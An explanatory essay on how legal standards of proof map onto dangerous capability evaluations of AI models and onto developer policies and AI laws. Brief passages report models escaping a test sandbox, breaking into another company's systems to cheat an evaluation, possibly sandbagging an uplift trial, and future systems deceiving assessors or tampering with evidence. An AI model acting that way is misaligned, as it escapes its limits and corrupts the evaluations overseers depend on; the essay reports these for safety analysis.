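# The standard of proof for dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

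## What is a standard of proof, and what does a dangerous capability evaluation have to prove?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Common examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, and some government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run their own. Someone then has to use the results to decide whether to release the model, release it with stronger safeguards, or hold it back.

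Evaluation results rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. A model that fails a task with one prompt may manage it with a better one, and a model that does well in a written virology exam may still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Decision-makers therefore need a standard of proof, which is the legal term for how strongly the evidence must support a claim before they may act on it. American courts use three main standards, and judges have explained unusually clearly why they chose one over another.

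### The three legal standards

In an ordinary civil case, where one private party sues another over money, the standard is *preponderance of the evidence*, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had paid its sales representatives no overtime and argued that they fell under an exemption for outside salesmen. The lower courts required clear and convincing proof of the exemption, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance was enough. The justices wrote that courts require stronger proof when a statute or the Constitution calls for it, or in rare cases where the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual. Public importance alone does not raise the standard. The workers had argued that fair wages deserve a tougher test because they are a matter of public interest, and the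 justices replied that laws against workplace discrimination also serve the public, yet courts apply those on a preponderance.

*Clear and convincing evidence* is the intermediate standard. Courts use it when a person could lose something more important than money, such as citizenship or parental rights, and in some states when a plaintiff alleges fraud. *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* is the standard in criminal trials.

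The classic explanation of why criminal and civil standards differ comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the evidence might not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but applied the lower standard that state law set for juvenile cases, a preponderance of the evidence. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime, for children as well as adults.

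Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed and wrote separately to say why. Nobody in a courtroom can know for certain what happened. They can only form a belief about what probably happened, and sometimes the belief will be wrong. It can go wrong in two ways: the court convicts an innocent person or acquits a guilty one. A lower standard means fewer acquittals of the guilty and more convictions of the innocent, and a higher standard does the reverse. The choice should therefore depend on how bad each mistake is. In a dispute over money the two mistakes are about equally bad, so a preponderance makes sense. In a criminal trial, Harlan thought, convicting the innocent is far worse. (In a footnote he pointed to a 1968 article by the legal scholar John Kaplan, which had already analysed standards of proof with mathematical decision theory.)

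*Addington v. Texas* (1979) began when Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was probably dangerous. One Texas court thought the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, while the state's highest court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence.

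The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard because the patient would share the risk of error equally with the state despite having much more to lose. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too high, partly because doctors and relatives keep watching a committed patient and can get a mistake corrected, and partly because going free without treatment is also bad for a seriously ill person. Most important here, the Court saw "a serious question" whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous, because a psychiatrist's opinion is based on impressions and experience rather than the "specific, knowable facts" at issue in a criminal trial. If no available evidence can meet a standard, whoever has to meet it will lose every case.

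That worry partly applies to AI models. Evaluators can usually find out whether a model can find a flaw in a given piece of software by running the model. Whether somebody will use it to bring down a hospital network is a forecast, closer to the Texas psychiatrists' predictions. Evaluations involve both kinds of question, and a standard of proof that is reasonable for the first may be impossible to meet for the second.

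### Putting numbers on the words

None of the three phrases contains a number, so researchers have asked judges to supply one. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, reported a mail survey in which state and federal judges translated the civil and criminal standards into probabilities. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, wrote to every federal judge in the country and got 195 completed questionnaires back. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, filled in a similar form at training conferences. Their average answers, in percent, were:

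| Survey | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan | 61 | – | 89 |
| McCauliff | 55 | 75 | 90 |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 54 | 73 | 90 |

Theorists reach a similar figure for reasonable doubt, 90 percent, by a different method. Dhami's *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* traces it to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that acquitting ten guilty people is better than convicting one innocent person.

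Individual judges disagreed more than the averages suggest. Of the 171 federal judges who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 chose 100 percent. In an earlier poll of ten judges in one New York district, which McCauliff reprints, answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent, and two judges could not put a number on the intermediate standard. Judge Jack Weinstein, who ran that poll, pointed out that a court that required 100 percent certainty would never convict anybody. Likewise, no AI company could meet a standard that required it to be certain a model is harmless.

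Jurors may not apply the standards as differently as the law intends. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the 69 Illinois jurors in the early surveys put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 7.9 out of ten and preponderance of the evidence at 7.3. On those answers, it would hardly matter which instruction a judge gave. Solan argues in *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases* that clear and convincing evidence may in practice be harder to establish than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the usual criminal instruction leads jurors to look for an alternative story from the defendant.

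Stating a standard of proof as a number seems to help people apply it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, in which students gave verdicts in mock criminal trials. Rewording the legal definitions made no difference to the verdicts, but when the standard was given as 51, 71 or 91 percent, the students acquitted more often as the number rose.

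Courts still avoid numbers. Many appeals courts have cautioned trial judges against explaining reasonable doubt to juries at all, which Newman (2019) calls astonishing. Several judges told McCauliff that proof is a matter of quality, or that judges do not think in percentages. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected that when a court announces an acceptable rate of error, it tells jurors that they may knowingly run that risk with the defendant, which may make them less careful. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the standard treatise on evidence and whom Harlan quotes in *Winship*, observed that nobody has found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something.

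Most of these objections concern jurors, whereas AI evaluators already work with pass rates and margins of error. Wigmore's point still applies, however. A model's score on a test is a measurement, but the probability that the model is dangerous, given that score, is still somebody's belief, even if it is written as 90 percent.

### Standard, burden and default

People often say "burden of proof" when they mean the standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court complained about this in a footnote to *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Limited Partnership* (2011) and distinguished the two terms. The standard of proof is the degree of certainty that the evidence has to produce. The burden of proof is the duty to produce that evidence, and it falls on the party that loses if the standard is not met. Lawyers sometimes split the burden into a duty to come forward with evidence and a duty to persuade. In a criminal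 trial, the prosecution carries the burden and the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In the overtime case, the employer carried the burden and the standard was a preponderance of the evidence.

The standard also stays the same when the evidence changes. When Microsoft tried to prove i4i's patent invalid, it asked for a lower standard for evidence that the patent examiner had never seen. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, writing that new evidence may well carry more weight with a jury but must meet the same standard.

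A third term, the default rule, is useful for AI models. It determines what happens to the model when the evidence is inconclusive. A lawsuit hardly needs a separate name for this, because if the party with the burden of proof fails, the other wins. A company with an inconclusive test has more options. It could release the model anyway, release it to a few vetted customers, add safeguards as a precaution, or test for another month. Placing the burden of proof on the developer does not determine which of these should happen.

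### What evaluators test, and how

A standard of proof needs a specific claim to apply to, and "this model is dangerous" is too vague to prove or disprove. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), begins by separating impressive skills from dangerous ones. A skill is dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice as well as knowledge, and a model that supplies the knowledge doesn't remove the other obstacles. A novice with that knowledge may still be far from the goal, but it may be all that a well-equipped laboratory was missing.

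The claim is roughly that a person with a given amount of training and equipment could do a particular harmful thing with this model, and could not do it, or not nearly so easily, without the model. Developers and regulators write versions of such claims in advance as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold matters as much as the standard of proof. If a threshold is worded as "material" help and nobody has defined how much help is material, two evaluators can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed it, and more testing will not resolve their disagreement.

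Evaluators have four main kinds of test. The easiest to run is a set of questions, often multiple choice, on a subject such as virology or chemistry. Anyone can rerun it on the next model and compare the scores. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had scored above expert baselines on a range of biology and chemistry tests. But a question set measures knowledge, and many people who know how a procedure works can't carry it out.

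Agent tasks come closer to testing what a model can do in practice. Evaluators give the model tools, such as a command line and a network of practice machines, and ask it to complete a task with many steps, like breaking into a protected server. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. These tests can also go wrong in ways that exams don't. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This left their scores on the intended tasks of little use as evidence, though the break-in itself was very direct evidence of cyber capability.

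In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, then say how useful it was. They can follow up a promising answer and notice errors that an automatic grader would miss. But their conclusion is an expert opinion, and another expert might reach a different one. Of the four kinds of test, this most resembles the psychiatric testimony in *Addington*.

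An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It tests the spelled-out claim most directly, because it measures the difference the model makes, but it is slow and expensive. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54 percent of the other group did. But in a trial where 153 participants worked in a physical laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The two results are compatible, since writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks, but if an evaluator had seen only one result, their verdict would probably depend on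 which.

All of these tests depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability. If evaluators don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can look harmless.

If the evaluators conclude from the tests that the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards tied to that threshold (such as filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security against theft of the model) or delays release until those safeguards are ready. If the evaluators conclude that it has not, the developer releases the model with ordinary protections.

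### Two errors and two claims

Harlan's two mistakes have exact counterparts in dangerous capability evaluations. In the table, "safe" means "lacks the dangerous capability". A model that has the capability may still be safe to release with good safeguards, but showing that takes a different argument.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators declare it dangerous** | Correct warning | False alarm |
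| **Evaluators declare it safe** | False clearance | Correct clearance |

A false alarm corresponds to convicting the innocent, and a false clearance to acquitting the guilty. Criminal law treats convicting the innocent as much worse because a person's liberty and reputation are at stake. The same ranking may not hold for software that might help someone build a weapon.

This is where borrowing a legal standard gets tricky. "The evidence should be beyond a reasonable doubt" sounds like a call for caution, but evidence of what? "The model is dangerous" and "the model is safe" are different claims, and a demanding standard for one of them is a lenient standard for the other. Suppose that the evaluators, having seen all the evidence, put the probability that a model has the capability at 60 percent. If a regulator may restrict a model only on proof of danger beyond a reasonable doubt, 60 percent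 falls far short of 90 and the model goes out. If the developer may release a model only on proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the probability that it is safe is 40 percent, and the model stays in. The evidence and the standard are the same in both cases. Taking 50, 75 and 90 percent as round figures for the three standards gives:

| Standard | If someone must prove danger, the model goes out when the probability of danger is | If someone must prove safety, the model goes out when the probability of danger is |
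|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 50 percent or less | below 50 percent |
| Clear and convincing | below 75 percent | 25 percent or less |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | below 90 percent | 10 percent or less |

Under a preponderance standard, it makes almost no difference whether an evaluation has to prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, because the results differ only in an exact tie. The choice matters more as the standard rises. At the criminal standard, requiring proof of danger lets through a model that is 85 percent likely to be dangerous, while requiring proof of safety stops a model that is 85 percent likely to be safe.

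Patent law has this asymmetry. *Microsoft v. i4i* requires clear and convincing proof that a patent is *invalid*, so a juror who thinks a patent is 70 percent likely to be invalid should still uphold it, even though that leaves only a 30 percent chance that it is valid. Congress may have been right to protect patent holders this way, but the result is not a demanding standard for validity.

Similarly, an acquittal in a criminal court means that the prosecution failed to prove guilt, not that the defendant is innocent. A developer that reports "no proof of dangerous capability" also has not shown that its model is safe. If evaluators must be 90 percent confident to conclude either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, a model with a 10 to 90 percent probability of being dangerous has not been proved dangerous or safe, and the default rule decides what happens to it. A weak test, such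 as ten easy questions and an afternoon of prompting, leaves many models in that range because it will seldom prove that a model is dangerous and will not prove that it is safe.

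## What standard do developers and lawmakers use now?

The leading developers' safety policies and the main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union usually use phrases such as "strong argument", "acceptable" risk or "reasonable care". None of them uses the courts' three phrases or puts a number on how sure anyone must be that a model is safe. How demanding a phrase is depends on which claim it applies to, who has to establish the claim, and what happens to the model if they can't.

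### Anthropic's required showing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closest to a courtroom rule. It has revised its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, several times. Under version 2.2 (2025), every model started with baseline safeguards called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed stronger safeguards, usually ASL-3. The threshold that has caused the most trouble concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

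Whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one to be fully tested, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach any threshold. The company had to make a "compelling case" that it had found the most likely routes to harm, and run tests that gave "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers had to try to elicit those skills from a version of the model without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full tests.

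If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it could remain "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction" for a long time, even if its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. If it then failed to show that the ASL-3 safeguards were good enough, it would restrict the model's release and hold back further scaling.

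In legal terms, the developer had the burden of proving that the model was safe, and the default was caution if it couldn't. "Strong evidence" and "compelling case" sound like the legal standard of clear and convincing evidence. But the developer only had to show that the model was *unlikely* to reach a threshold, and nobody defined "unlikely". If it means a probability of 30 percent, then even the strongest possible evidence for that figure leaves a 30 percent chance that a cleared model reaches the threshold.

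Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had made its case. No independent judge was involved, unlike in the overtime dispute, where the employer could not rule on its own exemption.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a standard that was easier to measure, with tests chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer between the model under test and the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with an "affirmative case" that the model was far enough from the threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also dropped the buffer. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

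### The case of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model crossed the CBRN threshold.

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes the system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests. Expert red-teamers saw substantially more risk in parts of the route to a biological weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, it did about as well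 as Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

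*Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the system card, reports that the control group scored 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. The uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk.

But the trial was too small to separate 2.53 from 2.8. If the 13 points are the spread of individual scores in groups of about nine people, a 95 percent range for the true ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If every ratio was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 30 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2.8. (If the 13 points are instead the margin of error on each group's average, the uncertainty is greater.) On this rough calculation, the trial alone would have shown safety with a probability of about 70 percent. That would have met the preponderance of the evidence standard, narrowly missed the 75 percent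 that judges associate with clear and convincing evidence, and fallen well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Anthropic considered Opus 4's result close to the threshold and said that, given the model's better performance, it "could not rule out the need" for the ASL-3 safeguards. It expected that determining whether a model had crossed a threshold would take longer as models got closer to it, and it was still studying Opus 4 when it released the model.

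At the same time, Anthropic found that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4. It also allowed a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, to stay on the baseline safeguards because that model's improvements were more modest and did not approach the threshold. The required showing was therefore possible in May 2025, and Anthropic failed to make it for only one of the two models.

Anthropic also gave up fairly little by acting on an unproved danger. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic expected them to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests by mistake. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution",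 and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed the model didn't need them. It also wanted practice in running the safeguards before it was certain to need them. A company that had to cancel a release might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that later expert uplift trials, scored on a different basis, also came close to the limit Anthropic had set beforehand. The limit was an uplift of 2 times. Opus 4 gave 1.82, and its successor, Opus 4.5, gave 1.97. Experts then found the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and more prone to critical errors. The newer model may be less capable, or it may have recognised the trial as a test and deliberately underperformed, in which case the lower score is weak evidence of safety.

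### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that fixed capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. By then its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and there are more powerful models by the time such a study ends. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity", and the decision about a model in that zone depends on the default rule.

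Anthropic had the same difficulty with research skills. Another of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it was required to do only if the model had crossed the threshold.

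The old rule already covered models that nobody could classify, so ambiguity would not have been a reason to drop it if caution had stayed easy. Anthropic's other reasons concern the difficulty of caution at higher levels. The company thought it might be unable to meet the requirements there alone, and cited a RAND report that called the highest grade of security for a model "currently not possible". It also complained that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting governments and competitors to act. And it argued that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version has no such general commitment.

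### What a "strong argument" has to show

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its central phrase is "strong argument", and the claim to be argued has changed since version 2.2, which was about what a model could do. For ordinary biological and chemical weapons, a developer should now argue strongly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. A very capable model can pass this test if its safeguards are good. Evaluators have to measure what the model can do and also forecast what people will do, which is closer to the kind of prediction that troubled the Supreme Court in *Addington*.

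A "strong argument" is probably close to clear and convincing evidence, but Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and different countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence".

Anthropic also recommends that every leading developer make these strong arguments, but writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards for biology, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

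Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on evidence about its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold (described below), and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay until it has that argument. If it has "strong evidence" that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

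This reverses the effect of doubt. Under version 2.2, inconclusive evidence about a model led to stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic does not have to keep its promise to delay if the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, and it expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. The standard of proof is still demanding, but the company previously had to meet it to continue, and now someone has to meet it before the company must stop.

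Anthropic's phrase "very high evidentiary standards" appears only in the recommendations for AI systems that can automate research. The reasoning is that by the time such systems exist, AI may be doing much of the analysis for risk assessments and may be good at deceiving people. Anyone assessing the threat from these systems should therefore consider that they may have tampered with the evidence. A court would treat possible tampering mainly as a question about a witness's credibility and would leave the standard of proof unchanged, as the Supreme Court did when Microsoft brought new evidence against i4i's patent. Anthropic's phrase seems to cover both the quality and the amount of evidence required.

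Anthropic grades the conclusions of its risk reports in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe hidden misalignment throughout its models as "very unlikely" and particular training processes as "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. These grades are more informative than a verdict of safe or unsafe, although readers may disagree about what "somewhat unlikely" means as much as judges do about reasonable doubt.

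### A threshold crossed by forecast

The automated research threshold got its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. If AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year, measured in effective computing power, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

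The second route combines several standards. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. It need only be "plausible" that the automation of research is substantially responsible, and continuing the trend must seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration. "Likely" resembles a preponderance of the evidence. "Plausible" is weaker than any of the three trial standards and closer to the reasonable suspicion that American police need to stop someone briefly in the street. A low standard suits an early warning, which is meant to identify danger before it is certain.

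In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

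Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to show that crossing the threshold was unlikely. With a factor of 1.97 and a sceptical reviewer, it would probably have failed, and the stronger safeguards would have followed automatically. Under the new rule, in version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is, so the company remains below it while the question is open.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are consistent because the filing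 was about a trend rather than a single model.

Deciding by forecast is faster than waiting for benchmark results, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic had already told investors that it once failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not publish enough of its forecasts for readers to judge them, and the filing did not name the future models or give a date. People outside the company therefore cannot easily tell whether the determination rests on a preponderance of the evidence or on much less.

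### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices with some technical background create a known threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

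In July 2025, OpenAI faced a problem similar to that of Opus 4 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as High capability. Within a few months of each other, both companies had decided that doubt about a biological threshold was enough to justify extra safeguards on a model they were going to release in any case.

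OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, require the company to slow down only after it has established certain facts.

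Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, deals with uncertainty by setting alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels", the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reaches an alert threshold in early warning tests, the company has to respond, even though the model may not have reached the critical level. In August 2025, its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google added safeguards while it investigated further.

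An alert threshold partly substitutes for a higher standard of proof. Suppose a developer wants to be 90 percent sure of catching a model that can do a dangerous task. It could wait for better evidence about the task itself, or it could act as soon as the model can do an easier one. The second option is faster but produces more false alarms. How well it works depends on the size of the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous capability. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer because it could not determine how large that gap should be.

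The European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, brings similar ideas closer to law. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, the developer must define risk tiers in advance, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise must add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof and the default is caution, much as in Anthropic's version 2.2. The code sets no fixed standard of proof, though a developer with weak tests should in principle need a wider margin.

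### How California's wording changed

Legislators have had to choose words that a court could enforce. In 2024, drafters changed the central test in California's SB 1047 twice before the governor vetoed the bill.

| Version | What the developer would have had to do | Closest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive safety determination" (February 2024) | Certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one | Proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt |
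| "Reasonable assurance" (mid-2024) | Have a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Roughly, clear and convincing evidence of safety |
| "Reasonable care" (August 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The law of negligence |

The first version resembles the criminal standard because a juror who convicts must also have excluded every reasonable possibility that the defendant is innocent. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to take on all of the bill's safety duties.

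"Reasonable assurance" comes from auditing, where it means high but not absolute confidence. The amended bill made clear that reasonable assurance did not require practical certainty. The comparison with clear and convincing evidence is loose, since no court ever had the chance to interpret "reasonable assurance".

The last change, to "reasonable care", introduced a different kind of requirement, one about how the developer behaves. A company can do everything that a sensible developer would do and still release a dangerous model. The change also moved the burden of proof. Under the first version, the developer had to establish in advance that its model was safe. Under the last, the state's attorney general would have had to prove in court that the developer had been careless, and the ordinary standard for that in a California civil case is a preponderance of the evidence.

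### The laws that passed

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and does not require developers to prove that their models are safe. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. They can choose "strong evidence", "strong argument" or something weaker as their standard, but they must follow the framework they publish. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

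The relevant wording is therefore in whatever a company files for this purpose, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic meets the requirement partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions like California's to Anthropic's compliance documents.

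SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is the closest the law comes to a standard for declaring a model safe. A developer that wrongly announces that its model lacks a dangerous capability has a defence if it meets both conditions, and a claim could be reasonable on much less than clear and convincing evidence. A developer that ran one inexpensive test and reported the result accurately might well avoid a penalty.

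The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because this rule concerned the model itself, a developer could have broken it despite taking every reasonable care. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports.

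### Evidence before a judge

Anthropic now wants federal legislation to require more than publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that the law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies, and should limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves. A draft bill that the company put forward in October 2026 would have the Commerce Department present its evidence to a federal judge. This is much closer to a court's standard of proof than any of the company policies, because someone other than the developer would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

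It would also put the burden of proof on the government. Unless the bill set a higher standard, the judge would probably apply a preponderance of the evidence, as in *E.M.D. Sales*. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models, for example, had crossed the automated research threshold, but most of the researchers who had studied the question leaned toward thinking they hadn't. If the judge in a case about those models agreed with most of the researchers, the government would lose, even though preponderance is the lowest of the three standards.

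## How do the costs of error set the standard?

A judge who decides by a preponderance of the evidence treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. For an AI model, one may be much worse than the other. A false clearance might contribute to an epidemic, while a false alarm might cost a company a few weeks of sales. John Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), which Justice Harlan cited in *Winship*, gives a formula for how far the standard should move when one mistake is worse than the other.

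### Kaplan's rule

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The usual method is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost, which is calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

*The Uncertainty of Proof* describes how Kaplan applied this to juries. The expected cost of convicting is the probability that the defendant is innocent multiplied by the harm of convicting an innocent person. The expected cost of acquitting is the probability that the defendant is guilty multiplied by the harm of acquitting a guilty person. The jury should convict when acquitting has the higher expected cost.

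An evaluator can do the same sum for a model. Call p the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a false clearance cost L units, so that L is the cost ratio. Restricting the model is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Clearing the model is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so its expected cost is pL. Restricting is the better choice when pL is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

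p > 1 / (1 + L)

The evaluator should clear the model only when the probability that it is safe is at least L / (1 + L).

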